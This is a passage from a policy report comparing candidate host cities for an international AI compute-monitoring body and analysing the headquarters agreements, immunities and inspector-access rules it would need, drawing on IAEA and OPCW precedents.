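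*Rival cities vie to 'poach' international organisations from Geneva* (Ruehl, 2026) describes a contest for influence that involves both EU capitals and Gulf states. Austria and Italy are reportedly campaigning for some of Geneva's organisations. The children's agency UNICEF is already moving much of its Geneva work to Rome, and the International Labour Organization may send several hundred jobs to Turin, according to World Radio Switzerland. A large delegation from Qatar reportedly came to Geneva to propose Doha as the base for the UN's humanitarian work.

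This competition began before the present cuts. An earlier Swissinfo article on a study of Geneva's future listed Montreal, Bonn, Budapest, Manila and Copenhagen among the city's rivals, and reported about 21 partial moves away from Geneva since 2008. Organisations seldom leave altogether, but they do move support staff to cheaper places. An AI monitoring body in Geneva would have the same financial reason to move its support staff, some of whom would have access to its servers.

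The cuts might help a new organization, though. The International Labour Organization has vacated two of the eleven floors it used, so office space is available, and many experienced international staff in the city are looking for work. The Swiss government wants to reverse the decline, so it would have reason to make a generous offer. It will also host the next global AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). Hosting the summit doesn't commit Switzerland to hosting a permanent body, but it would be a natural occasion to propose one.

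### The Hague

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is perhaps the closest existing match for an AI inspectorate, since much of its work takes place in commercial plants that make ordinary products. Its inspectors need to confirm that a factory isn't producing weapons, but they must not learn more than necessary about its processes. An inspector in an AI data centre would have a similar task. The organisation is based in The Hague, and in 2023 it opened a Centre for Chemistry and Technology just outside the city, with a laboratory and a training area.

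The organisation's way of analysing samples would be hard to copy. Its laboratory outside The Hague prepares samples and test materials, but it also relies on national laboratories that have passed its proficiency tests. When inspectors bring back a sample from a suspected attack, the organisation can send portions to at least two of these laboratories in different countries, without telling them where the sample came from. An AI monitoring body could not safely do this with a company's training code, because every laboratory would receive a usable copy and experts might well recognise the owner from the contents. A single secure facility would reduce the risk of leaks, but everyone would have to trust that facility and its host.

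The Netherlands is the only one of the three European hosts in a military alliance. It helped found NATO in 1949 and is bound to aid the United States against an attack in the area the treaty covers. Russia and China still joined a chemical weapons treaty that named The Hague as its seat. However, the Netherlands has a larger stake in AI than it had in chemical weapons. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government restricts their sale to China. A monitoring body in The Hague would ask the Dutch government for data about ASML's customers while that government was taking sides in the dispute over who may buy the machines.

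Dutch espionage law looks better than Austria's. A law in force since May 2025 punishes people who secretly act for a foreign government in ways they know are dangerous, even if no state secret is involved. The maximum sentence is eight years in prison, or twelve in the most serious cases. The law appears to cover dangers to international organisations as well as to the Dutch state and its allies. The Netherlands had good reason to adopt it, because in April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian officers in a car park beside the chemical weapons inspectorate, with equipment for breaking into the inspectorate's wireless network. The officers had diplomatic passports, and the Dutch government put them on a plane to Moscow.

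Each organisation that moves to The Hague negotiates its own seat agreement, because the Netherlands has no single law like Switzerland's that sets the terms for newcomers. Dutch officials have plenty of practice at this, since the city houses the International Court of Justice and the International Criminal Court. The criminal court's judges and prosecutors have come under American sanctions. Office and living costs are lower than in Geneva. The Netherlands held the first international summit on governing military AI in 2023, but it does not seem to have bid to host an AI organisation.

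### Shanghai

China can now point to an AI organisation of its own. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in the city. Its stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

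The Shanghai organisation's functions are modest. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by RCC, a communications body for post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. The organisation is also meant to widen access to AI. Nothing on the list would involve checking what a member does in its data centres. Like Austria's proposed centre, the organisation is for cooperation, but it already has members and a founding treaty.

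Most of its members are developing countries. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists 10 African countries, 12 Asian countries, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders. China brings the total to 29, so the United States, Canada, Britain and the countries of the European Union were not founders. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam had also signed by the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), bringing the total to 37.

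Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South. Guterres attended the ceremony and told the conference the next day that every nation needed a seat at the table. Analysts cited by TNW see the organisation as a body for countries outside Western arrangements such as the EU's AI Act and the G7. It could be useful to its members, but an inspectorate would have to cover the American companies that train many of the most capable models, and the United States has not joined.

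The foreign ministry's summary of the founding agreement mentions no privileges or immunities for the organisation's staff, premises or files. These protections may well be in the agreement itself or in a later headquarters agreement with China, like those it signed in 2016 with two development banks, one in Beijing and one in Shanghai. But a bank's staff do not look for violations by the host government. A body inspecting Chinese laboratories from a headquarters in China would need much stronger guarantees, and few outsiders could check whether China kept them.

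China's Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security and interests, even if they are not state secrets. An inspector's notes on a Chinese chip cluster could fall under it, so the body would need a clear exemption before its staff collected anything. It would need this exemption wherever it was based, but most of all in Shanghai, where police could still get to the files after the inspection.

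### Singapore, Nairobi and the Gulf states

Singapore belongs to no military alliance, although American warships use its naval base, and it keeps good relations with China. It has strong AI expertise and has hosted an Interpol cybercrime centre since 2015. But land and electricity are scarce, and the government largely stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022. Prime Minister Wong prefers practical cooperation to new structures, which suggests that Singapore would rather host a scheme for sharing incident reports than an inspectorate.

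Nairobi has the only UN headquarters in the developing world and would cost much less than Geneva. The UN's environment and human settlements programmes are based there, so Kenya has experience hosting a large international staff. Nairobi has no arms inspectorate, and the body would have to build most of its technical facilities itself. Kenya is also not neutral in the way Austria is, since the United States made it a "major non-NATO ally" in 2024, a status that eases military cooperation without a promise of mutual defence.

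The Gulf states can offer money, electricity and new buildings. Abu Dhabi already hosts the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), but the agency's legal protection was slow to follow. IRENA's members chose Abu Dhabi in June 2009, and in November 2012 its council was still considering the *Draft Agreement on Privileges and Immunities for the International Renewable Energy Agency* (2012), which was meant to settle immunities among the members. Such a delay is a bigger problem for a body that sends inspectors abroad than for one that promotes renewable energy.

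The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are also building some of the world's largest AI data centres, with American chips. If either hosted the body, the host would be an important state to inspect. Several Gulf states house American forces, and in June 2025 Iran fired missiles at the American air base in Qatar. Negotiators would have to decide whether to keep the only complete archive of the world's chip clusters within range of another such attack.

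Britain also hoped to host such a body. In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that the country should become the geographical home of global AI safety regulation, and newspapers reported plans to propose an international body in London. The government held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November and founded a national institute that tests AI models, but the international body was never created. As a nuclear-armed NATO member with very close intelligence ties to Washington, Britain would have struggled to persuade China that an archive in London was safe.

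### How the main candidates compare

On practical grounds, Vienna looks strongest. It has inspectors, cheap premises and a government that wants an AI centre, and its main legal weakness would shrink if parliament passed the espionage bill. Geneva could probably conclude a headquarters agreement faster. The Hague has the most relevant inspectorate and apparently the best law against spying, but the Netherlands is an American ally with a large stake in the chip trade. Shanghai has the only AI organisation founded by states, but China is one of the two countries the body most needs to inspect.

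| | Vienna | Geneva | The Hague | Shanghai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutrality and alliances | Neutral; EU member, bound by EU sanctions | Neutral; outside the EU, chooses whether to join its sanctions | NATO and EU member | China would be host and a main inspected state |
| Host-state law | General hosting law since 2021 | Host State Act; government can conclude agreements itself | Separate agreement with each organisation | Official summary of the AI organisation's treaty mentions no immunities |
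| Inspection bodies and laboratories | IAEA and its laboratories; test-ban commission | No inspectorate; government laboratory at Spiez | Chemical weapons inspectorate and its laboratory | No international inspectorate |
| Law against spying on organisations | Only if Austria is harmed too; bill in consultation since November 2026 | Unclear for international bodies | Appears to cover them since 2025 | Protects China's own security |
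| Cost | Lower than Geneva; token rent for UN bodies | Very high; spare offices after job cuts | Lower than Geneva | Lower than Geneva |
| AI bid | UN cooperation centre, proposed October 2026 | AI summit in June 2027; no bid for a permanent body | None known | Cooperation organisation, founded July 2026 |

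## What does a host state promise in a headquarters agreement?

In a headquarters agreement, the host state promises to stay out of the organisation's premises and to help with services the organisation can't provide for itself, such as police protection and electricity. The IAEA's agreement with Austria (IAEA 1957) is worth reading closely because it is still in force and Vienna is a leading candidate to host an AI body. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) reused much of its wording in an agreement with the Netherlands (OPCW 1997), which is more precise in places and lets some injured people sue.

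### Whose law applies in the building

Austria recognises the "extraterritoriality" of the IAEA's headquarters, but the site remains part of Austria. Austria gave the agency permanent use and control of it. Except where the agreement provides otherwise, Austrian law still applies there and Austrian courts keep jurisdiction over what happens there. If one employee stole another's laptop in the canteen, an Austrian court could try the thief. The Dutch agreement omits the word "extraterritoriality" and promises only inviolability.

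The organisation also benefits from keeping its site under local law. The IAEA has no criminal code and no courts for ordinary crimes or contract disputes, so if Austrian law did not apply at its headquarters, nothing would replace it.

The IAEA can make regulations for its headquarters site where its work requires them, and Austrian laws that conflict with those regulations don't apply there. Austria can take a dispute to arbitration, but the regulation applies until the arbitrators rule. The OPCW has the same power in The Hague. Both hosts can still enforce reasonable fire rules, and Austria can also enforce sanitary rules. For an AI body, the power to make regulations may be the most useful one in the agreement, because the body could write its own data-handling rules without waiting for the host's parliament to exempt it.

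### Police and neighbours

Austrian officials may not enter the IAEA's site on official business without the Director General's consent, and this includes bailiffs who want to deliver a summons or seize an employee's property. In return, the agency must not shelter people who are avoiding arrest, extradition or a summons.

The Dutch agreement also requires an official whom the Director-General has let in to leave immediately on request. In a fire, the fire service may assume consent if nobody can reach the Director-General in time. An AI body would have to plan for this, since firefighters could enter a server hall that holds a company's training code. It could agree with the local fire service in advance on who would come and what they could carry in.

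Austria must use "due diligence" to keep intruders and disturbances away from the IAEA, and must post police on the boundary as needed. Police come inside only if the Director General asks for them. Due diligence means making a reasonable effort, so Austria would not break the agreement merely because a determined intruder got through. Austria must also take reasonable steps to stop neighbours from using their land or buildings in ways that obstruct the agency's work. The drafters were probably thinking of noise and smoke, but the IAEA could argue that the clause also covers spying from a nearby flat.

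### Utilities, messages and equipment

Austria must use whatever powers it has to keep the IAEA supplied with public services, from electricity and telephones to snow clearance, which is a weaker promise than guaranteeing the supply. If a service fails, Austria must treat the agency's needs as being as important as those of essential government departments. The IAEA is also entitled to the lowest comparable electricity rate that government offices pay, but only where Austrian authorities supply the power or control its price. Austria has since opened its electricity market to competition, so that entitlement is probably worth less than it was in 1957.

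The IAEA's official messages are immune from censorship and interception. The agency may use codes, which today would mean encryption, and its couriers and sealed bags have the same protection as diplomatic ones. The Dutch agreement lists software among the protected communications. Both agreements make the organisation's archives inviolable.

The IAEA pays no tax on its property and no customs duty on goods it imports for official use. Austria's import and export bans don't apply to those goods either, and the agreement expressly counts scientific and industrial equipment among them. The agency may resell these goods in Austria only on terms agreed with the government.

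The Netherlands has a special rule for the OPCW's computers. Their taxable value falls to zero over five years, and after two years the OPCW may sell them to businesses that account for the tax. An AI body would need a stricter rule because it might replace thousands of chips every few years, and a buyer could use the old ones to build an undeclared cluster.

### Staff and visitors

Austria must admit the IAEA's staff, member states' delegates, their families, invited experts and accredited journalists. It must issue their visas free of charge and "as promptly as possible", but the agreement sets no deadline. It cannot refuse or expel people because of their official work for the agency, even if it has no diplomatic relations with their country. It can expel someone who abuses the right of residence, but the foreign minister must first consult the delegate's government or, for staff, the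 Director General.

The OPCW obtained an extra promise for its inspectors, who may leave and re-enter the Netherlands by any means of transport, with their equipment and samples. Dutch authorities must also give them priority at customs and security "where appropriate". An AI body would want the same promise without that qualification, because a challenge inspection leaves no time for delays at the airport.

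IAEA staff pay no Austrian tax on their salaries. Most have functional immunity, and senior staff have the immunities of diplomats. Austrian citizens on the staff may have less protection, because Austria grants them most immunities only to the extent it accepts that international law requires them. Under both agreements, locally recruited workers on hourly pay don't count as officials. An Austrian court could therefore summon an hourly paid technician who had worked in the server hall, and the technician would have no personal immunity. An AI body should probably put everyone with access to its machines on a salary.

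### Lawsuits, security and termination

Nobody can take the IAEA to court in Austria unless it expressly waives its immunity in that case. Even then, a claimant who wins can't have a court seize the agency's property. The OPCW has slightly less protection. Its immunity covers only official activities, and people can sue it over death or personal injury that it or its officials cause in the Netherlands. They can also sue over vehicle accidents if insurance doesn't pay. But its property remains immune from seizure, so a successful claimant still depends on the OPCW to pay.

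Both organisations have much the same duty as the UN to waive an official's immunity. The Director-General decides whether to waive it, unless the accused is the Director-General, in which case the governing body decides.

Austria may take precautions for its own security, but if they affect any part of the agreement, it must approach the IAEA and the two must agree on the measures. The Dutch agreement has no such clause. The host of an AI body would almost certainly ask for one, and the body should insist that both sides agree on any measures, because otherwise the host could suspend any of its promises by citing national security.

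Disputes between Austria and the IAEA go to three arbitrators. Each side picks one, and those two pick the third. If they cannot agree within six months, the President of the International Court of Justice chooses. The 1957 agreement does not provide for a party that refuses to appoint its own arbitrator, so Austria could apparently stall a case that way. Under the Dutch agreement, the President can appoint the missing arbitrator after two months, and the wait for the third arbitrator is also two months instead of six.

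Neither host can end its agreement alone. Both agreements end by mutual consent, and the Austrian one also ends if the IAEA moves its headquarters out of Austria, which only the IAEA can decide to do.

Both hosts also promised to extend to the IAEA or the OPCW any better terms they later gave another intergovernmental organisation on a similar matter. Austria would therefore have reason to hesitate before giving an AI body generous tax exemptions, because the IAEA could claim them too. It could be more flexible on subjects that its 1957 agreement with the IAEA doesn't cover.

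### Can people harmed by the organisation go to court?

Immunity protects an organisation from hostile or careless national courts, but it can also leave a dismissed employee or an injured neighbour with nowhere to sue. The leading European case is *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 1999. Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy were British programmers who had worked since 1977 at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt, always under contracts with outside companies. When the last contract ended in 1990, they sued in Germany, arguing that a German law on temporary workers had made them employees of the agency. The agency claimed immunity, and the German labour courts dismissed the case.

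The judges in Strasbourg unanimously found that Germany had not violated the men's right of access to a court. They accepted that immunity has the legitimate purpose of keeping individual governments from interfering in an organisation's work. They then asked whether the restriction was proportionate. An important factor was whether the men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights. The judges thought they did, because the space agency had an independent appeals board, and the men could also have sued the companies that hired them out.

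The weakness in this reasoning is that the appeals board heard only staff cases, and the dispute was over whether the two men were staff. The judges replied that the board could have decided that question itself. An AI body would probably get many of its data-centre technicians from outside companies. It could avoid the same dispute by stating in its rules that contractors may use its appeals board.

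In September 2022 the Austrian Constitutional Court (2022) declared parts of the headquarters agreement of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, unconstitutional. It had never before done this to a treaty. As a speaker in the Austrian Parliament later explained, OPEC's immunity had denied its employees access to the courts in labour disputes. OPEC had no adequate alternative for resolving those disputes.

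The Austrian Constitutional Court (2021) rejected a similar challenge to the IAEA's immunity without deciding whether the immunity was proportionate. It reasoned that no court could deliver the lawsuit to the IAEA without its consent, so the case could not go ahead even without the immunity clause. An AI body in Vienna would be safer with a working staff tribunal from its first day, because a later challenge might not fail on procedural grounds.

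*Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica and Others v. the Netherlands* (2013), a European Court of Human Rights case, concerned much graver harm. In 1995 Bosnian Serb forces overran Srebrenica, a UN-declared safe area that a Dutch UN battalion was supposed to protect, and killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims. Victims' relatives and a foundation representing victims' families sued the Netherlands and the UN. The Dutch Supreme Court held in 2012 that the UN was immune, and the relatives complained to the European Court that this had denied them access to a court.

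The European Court of Human Rights declared the complaint inadmissible. It reasoned that peace operations under the Security Council's powers are fundamental to the UN's mission, and that national courts would interfere with that mission if they ruled on such operations without the UN's agreement. The allegation of genocide did not change this, because under international law the seriousness of an alleged wrong does not by itself allow a civil claim to override immunity. The court agreed with the relatives that they had no other way to bring their claim against the UN, but held that this alone did not make the immunity a violation.

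So an alternative remedy, which mattered so much in *Waite and Kennedy*, is not an absolute requirement for immunity. But the judges relied heavily on the Security Council's role, and an AI body created by an ordinary treaty could not count on the same deference. Still, European courts rarely set immunity aside. The Dutch Supreme Court has upheld it in at least nine cases.

American courts start from a statute when deciding whether an international organisation is immune from suit. In 2008 the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for lending to private companies, lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Farmers, fishermen and a village sued it in Washington, alleging that the plant had polluted their air, land and water. The IFC's internal audit had criticised its supervision of the project. Lower courts held that the IFC was almost completely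 immune, but the US Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to one in *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019).

The case concerned a 1945 law that gives international organisations the "same immunity" from lawsuits as foreign governments. In 1945 that immunity was nearly absolute. Since then, Congress has allowed lawsuits against foreign governments over commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States. The majority read the law as keeping the two immunities equal even when the rules for governments change, so people could now sue organisations on the same terms as foreign governments.

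The villagers still lost, because the D.C. Circuit held in *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* (2021) that the core of their complaint was the building and running of a plant in India, even though the IFC had made its lending decisions in Washington. In April 2022, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2022).

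An AI body would be more exposed to US lawsuits than the IFC in some respects. It would buy chips, software and perhaps cloud services from American companies, and a lawsuit over such a contract could well count as based on commercial activity in the United States. The 1945 law also lets the president limit or withdraw an organisation's immunities. But the US Supreme Court noted that this law only sets a default level of immunity, which an organisation's founding treaty can change. Negotiators should therefore write the body's immunity into its founding treaty.

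### Tribunals, arbitration and insurance

Defenders of immunity reply that it only moves disputes to other forums. *International Organisations Immunity from jurisdiction* (2002) describes the dominant theory, which holds that absolute immunity is justified because staff can go to internal tribunals and outsiders can go to arbitration. The IAEA and the OPCW must both provide ways to settle contract disputes, other private claims, and cases in which an official's immunity blocks a lawsuit. Staff of both can take employment disputes to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal in Geneva, whose judges work for neither body. Insurance covers ordinary accidents, and an organization can waive immunity in the remaining cases.

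This works well for staff and suppliers, but less well for people who have no contract with the organization. A supplier can insist on an arbitration clause before signing, but a pedestrian hit by an inspector's car has no chance to negotiate one. If the IAEA didn't provide a way to settle the pedestrian's claim, Austria could take the agency to arbitration under the headquarters agreement, but the pedestrian could not. The OPCW's exceptions to immunity for accidents and injuries address this problem, and they don't seem to have hurt its work. *Los privilegios e inmunidades de la Organización para la Prohibición* (2015) reports that the OPCW's immunities have caused almost no legal conflicts.

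An AI body's most expensive mistakes, though, would probably be leaks rather than accidents. If an employee leaked a company's training code, the company might claim billions of dollars, but the OPCW's exceptions would not help it because nobody would have been physically hurt. The body could accept binding arbitration for such claims, with closed hearings and a ceiling on compensation, and its members could promise in advance to cover the cost. Without such an arrangement, companies would have good reason to lobby their governments against admitting inspectors.

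### What an AI body would need beyond the old agreements

The needs below are inferences from the work the MIRI draft would give its technical body. The old agreements partly cover some of them.

**Power and network links.** The 1957 agreement entitles the IAEA to petrol for its official cars but does not cover fuel for generators. A facility with 10,000 H100 chips would need about 10 megawatts, including cooling. The host should promise a fixed amount of power through two separate grid connections, fuel for backup generators, and data cables that enter the site by different routes, so that a single digging accident can't cut them all.

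**Chips and test equipment.** The exemption Austria grants from import and export restrictions would cover AI chips, but it binds only Austria. An American export ban would still stop the chips from leaving the United States or an American supplier from servicing them. The body would also need exporting states to promise, preferably in the main treaty, a standing licence that covers replacement parts and software updates.

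The IAEA may run technical facilities of any type, including some outside its headquarters area. A separate agreement with Austria, approved by the IAEA board in 1982, covers its laboratories at Seibersdorf. But if a facility might endanger health, safety or property, the IAEA must agree on safeguards with the Austrian authorities. A laboratory that tested whether AI models can break into computer systems might well fall under such a rule, and the host could then claim a say in each test. The monitoring body should settle the containment measures with the host once, before the laboratory opens.

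**Freedom from the host's AI and data laws.** Training data often contains personal information. If people could use data protection law to make the body delete their details, it would have to alter its evidence. A power to override local law may not cover EU rules. The IAEA's 1957 agreement with Austria defines Austrian law as the constitution and the rules that Austrian authorities issue, but the EU's data protection regulation and AI Act come from the EU and apply in Austria directly. EU law preserves treaties that a country concluded before it joined, which helps the IAEA but would not help a new organisation. A body in Vienna or The Hague should therefore get a written exemption from the EU as well as from its host, while a body in Geneva would need one only from Switzerland.

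### A sample clause on electricity

A clause on power could read as follows:

> The host state shall ensure that the computing facility can draw 10 megawatts at all times. In a power shortage, the grid operator may reduce this supply, but not by a larger percentage than it reduces supply to the central government's data centres, and never to less than 2 megawatts. If the organisation objects to a reduction, an arbitrator both sides have appointed in advance shall decide within 72 hours. The host state shall carry out the decision immediately.

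Suppose the body is in Vienna and has just refused to give an Austrian ministry a file on a chip cluster. The next day, during a cold spell, the grid operator cuts power to the body's facility from 10 megawatts to 4, and to the government's data centres by a fifth. The body has to stop its rerun of a declared training run. It suspects retaliation, but the government says the cold spell made the cuts necessary.

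Under the 1957 wording, the government could reply that it had weighed the body's needs against those of its own departments and found that the departments could not spare more. The body would have to show that this was unreasonable, and appointing the full tribunal could itself take more than six months. Under the sample clause, the body would only have to show that its facility lost 60 per cent of its power while the government's data centres lost 20 per cent, without proving a motive. The arbitrator would then order the supply back up to 8 megawatts within three days. Meanwhile, the 2-megawatt minimum should keep the locks, cameras and archive working.

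The government could fairly want to put hospitals first in a real emergency, and the clause allows for this by letting the operator cut most of the facility's power as long as the government's own computers are cut equally. The facility's 10 megawatts is also only about a thousandth of Austria's peak winter demand. A more serious problem is that the government could move its important computing to a commercial provider and then cut power to its own data centres by 60 per cent with little disruption. Few governments would cut off their own emergency lines to win a dispute over a file, so this would be harder if the clause compared the facility with the police and emergency call centres.

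## Can a state refuse, search or arrest an inspector?

A state can usually refuse a particular inspector without giving a reason. Once it accepts an inspector, it normally promises not to arrest them or interfere with their papers. The inspected state has to make these promises itself because the headquarters agreement binds only the host state.

States' promises about nuclear inspections are spread over several documents. Most states have a safeguards agreement that follows a model text the IAEA drew up in the early 1970s. Many also have an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The version for the EU countries is the IAEA's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (1998). The inspectors' personal protection comes mainly from the general immunities agreement of 1959, which Britain published as the IAEA's *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic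 Energy Agency* (1962). Members can accept it with reservations. Under the model safeguards agreement, states that haven't accepted it must still give inspectors enough protection to do their work.

The rules for chemical inspections are simpler because the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* covers inspectors' designation, visas, equipment and immunities in one text, which every state that joins the convention accepts. An AI treaty would do better to follow this example because its inspectors would have to start work soon.

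### Names and visas

Under the model safeguards agreement, the IAEA sends the state each proposed inspector's name, nationality, grade and qualifications. The state has 30 days to say whether it accepts, and the IAEA apparently cannot treat silence as consent. The Additional Protocol reverses this rule, so an inspector counts as designated unless the state objects within three months. The chemical weapons annex also treats silence as acceptance, but after only 30 days.

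A state can later object to an inspector it has already accepted. At the IAEA, the inspector's designation ends immediately. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the objection takes effect after 30 days, and once a state has received notice of an inspection, it cannot have anyone removed from the team named in it. Without this last rule, a government could learn which plant the team was about to visit and then reject the only inspector who understood it.

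Neither system has a strong remedy against a state that rejects nearly every inspector. The head of the organisation can take the matter to the governing body, where the state's allies may protect it. The chemical weapons annex requires each state to accept enough inspectors for the organisation to rotate them, but it gives no number. An AI treaty could set a minimum and require some of the accepted inspectors to be specialists in chips or training software.

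An accepted inspector may still need a visa. The model safeguards agreement only requires the state to issue it "as quickly as possible". The Additional Protocol allows one month from the request, and the visa must be valid for at least a year. Chemical weapons inspectors get two-year visas, which the state must issue within the 30 days it has to consider their names. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* sets the shortest deadline, requiring states to issue the visa within 48 hours or when the team lands. No state has yet had to meet that deadline because the treaty is not in force.

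### Arrival with equipment

The 1959 agreement makes IAEA inspectors immune from arrest and detention, and bars officials from seizing their personal baggage, as far as their work requires. The agency's property is immune from search wherever it is, and import bans don't apply to equipment for official use. Read literally, these rules bar customs officers from opening a case of IAEA cameras without the agency's permission.

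The chemical weapons annex gives inspectors more protection but their equipment less. Like diplomats, inspectors are inviolable, so the police may not arrest them, even for something they did off duty, or enter the rooms where they are staying. But the state can examine their equipment at the airport while they watch. The convention's members approve a list of permitted equipment, and the inspectorate keeps each item in its custody and attaches documents and devices that show it is genuine. The state can turn away an item that lacks these or doesn't match its description, but it can't turn away approved equipment merely because it would find the results inconvenient.

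The chemical rule is more realistic for an AI monitoring body, because no government would let foreigners connect an unexamined computer to a data centre that might hold military work. But checking a laptop or a network meter would take longer than checking a chemical detector, because what the laptop or meter does depends on its software.

### Access to the site

Immunity protects inspectors from the police, but it doesn't entitle them to enter a building. Other clauses give them that right, and the notice required varies. Under the model safeguards agreement, the IAEA gives a week's notice of most routine inspections and 24 hours' notice at larger plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent. It can also carry out some routine inspections unannounced. The Additional Protocol generally requires 24 hours' notice, but only two hours if inspectors are already on the site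 and want to see another building. Chemical inspectors must reach the plant within 12 hours of landing, and the briefing before they start may last no more than three hours.

Officials of the inspected state may accompany the team everywhere, provided they don't delay it. They can also ask for managed access, which means agreed limits on what inspectors see, such as covers over secret equipment. Under the Additional Protocol, these limits must still let the IAEA give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear activity. In chemical plants, the state's or the company's staff usually take the photographs and samples at the inspectors' request.

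In a data centre, that would probably mean the operator's engineers typing commands while inspectors watched. This would make it harder for an inspector to steal a model, but easier for the operator to show a false log. The inspectors would need to compare the log with something else, such as readings from their own power meters.

### Leaving with samples and records

The chemical samples that inspectors carry are inviolable, and so are the team's papers. Inspectors analyse samples on site where possible, but can send them to outside laboratories if they consider it necessary. The state may keep a portion of each sample. Before leaving, the inspectors give the state their preliminary findings and a list of everything they are taking away, so that neither side can later dispute what left the plant.

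The model safeguards agreement lets a state keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises. The IAEA can study it there as often as it needs to, but cannot require the state to send a copy to Vienna. An AI treaty would probably need the same option for training code, because a copied file is as useful to a rival as the original.

Legal protection may not help inspectors much if soldiers are blocking the gate. In September 1991, Iraqi forces held 44 international inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because they refused to hand back documents about Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The inspectors told the outside world by satellite phone, and Iraq let them leave with the documents after the Security Council intervened. The Additional Protocol now requires states to protect communications between inspectors and headquarters, including data sent by unattended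 instruments. Inspectors from an AI monitoring body could report a blockade in the same way, but states would be very unlikely to let them transmit the disputed files.

### Protection after the visit

In both systems, immunity for official acts continues after the inspection ends. If a retired inspector came back as a tourist, the state could not lawfully prosecute them for what they had written in a report. Former inspectors have no such protection for private acts.

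The 1959 agreement also limits expulsion, much as Austria's headquarters agreement does. A government seldom needs to expel an inspector, because it can end the inspector's work in the country by withdrawing the designation, without having to prove anything.

### Transit states and inspectors in their own country

Chemical weapons inspectors passing through another member state have the same protection as diplomats in transit, and their samples and equipment remain inviolable. The IAEA's immunities agreement also covers journeys to and from an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, so its inspectors can change planes almost anywhere. An AI treaty might begin with only a few members. If Turkey or the United Arab Emirates had not joined, police could copy the contents of an inspector's laptop during a stopover in Istanbul or Dubai.

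The body could charter direct flights, as the chemical inspectorate can when scheduled flights are too slow. Each party to the Chemical Weapons Convention must provide a standing clearance number for such flights and approve the flight plan at least three hours before the team's final departure. A charter would cost more, but the body would need immunity from far fewer governments.

Inspectors may have less protection in their own country. Under the 1959 agreement, an inspector keeps immunity at home unless the state has made a reservation, because the agreement denies immunity at home to governments' delegates but not to IAEA staff. Staff are exempt from their own country's military service only if the state has approved a list that includes their names. For other staff, the agency can ask for a temporary deferment.

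The test-ban treaty avoids most of these problems by barring nationals of the inspected state and of the state that requested the inspection from the team. An AI body would find this rule hard to follow, because so many of the people who understand large training runs are American or Chinese. The rule would still be sensible for challenge inspections, because a government that cannot arrest one of its citizens for an honest report may be able to take away their security clearance or make it difficult for them to find another job.

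### How long could a state delay a new inspector?

Suppose the monitoring body wants to send a new specialist to check a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips. It sends the specialist's name to the state on 1 March, and the state takes all the time the rules allow. The Additional Protocol treats a notification as received seven days after the IAEA posts it, which adds a week.

| Step | Additional Protocol's limits | Chemical Weapons Convention's limits |
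| --- | --- | --- |
| Body sends the name | 1 March | 1 March |
| State receives it | 8 March | 1 March |
| Last day to object | 8 June | 31 March |
| Last day to issue a visa | 8 July | 31 March |
| Inspector can be at the site | 9 July | Early April |

Under the Additional Protocol's limits, the inspector arrives after 130 days. If the state rejects the first specialist on the last possible day and the body proposes another the next morning, the second arrives on 17 October. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's limits, a rejection adds only about a month. The model safeguards agreement sets no maximum delay, because its visa rule has no deadline and the state can keep rejecting names.

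An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second. If the chips run at 40 per cent of that speed during training, the data centre performs 4 × 10^18 operations per second. It would take about three days to pass 10^24 FLOP, the level above which the MIRI draft bans training. In 130 days it could perform 4.5 × 10^25, or 45 times the limit. Even in the 30 days in the chemical system, it could perform ten times the limit.

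The operator could then copy the finished model onto a few drives, delete the logs and show the inspector a data centre doing permitted work. A nuclear plant is harder to clean up, because particles of enriched uranium can stay on surfaces for years. Nuclear inspectors also have more time. The IAEA aims to detect within one month the diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb.

This is a worst case, because the body would normally have other accepted inspectors, and its cameras and meters would keep running in the meantime. Delay would matter most at the start of the treaty, before any state had accepted an inspector. Under the MIRI draft, states are expected to gather and declare their chips within 120 days. If the Additional Protocol's limits applied, the first inspectors could arrive ten days after that period ended.

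The model safeguards agreement covers this early period by letting inspectors start temporarily if the state and the IAEA cannot complete the first designations within 30 days. An AI treaty could combine this with the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that silence counts as acceptance and the test-ban treaty's 48-hour deadline for issuing visas.

### What Iran did in 2019 and 2023

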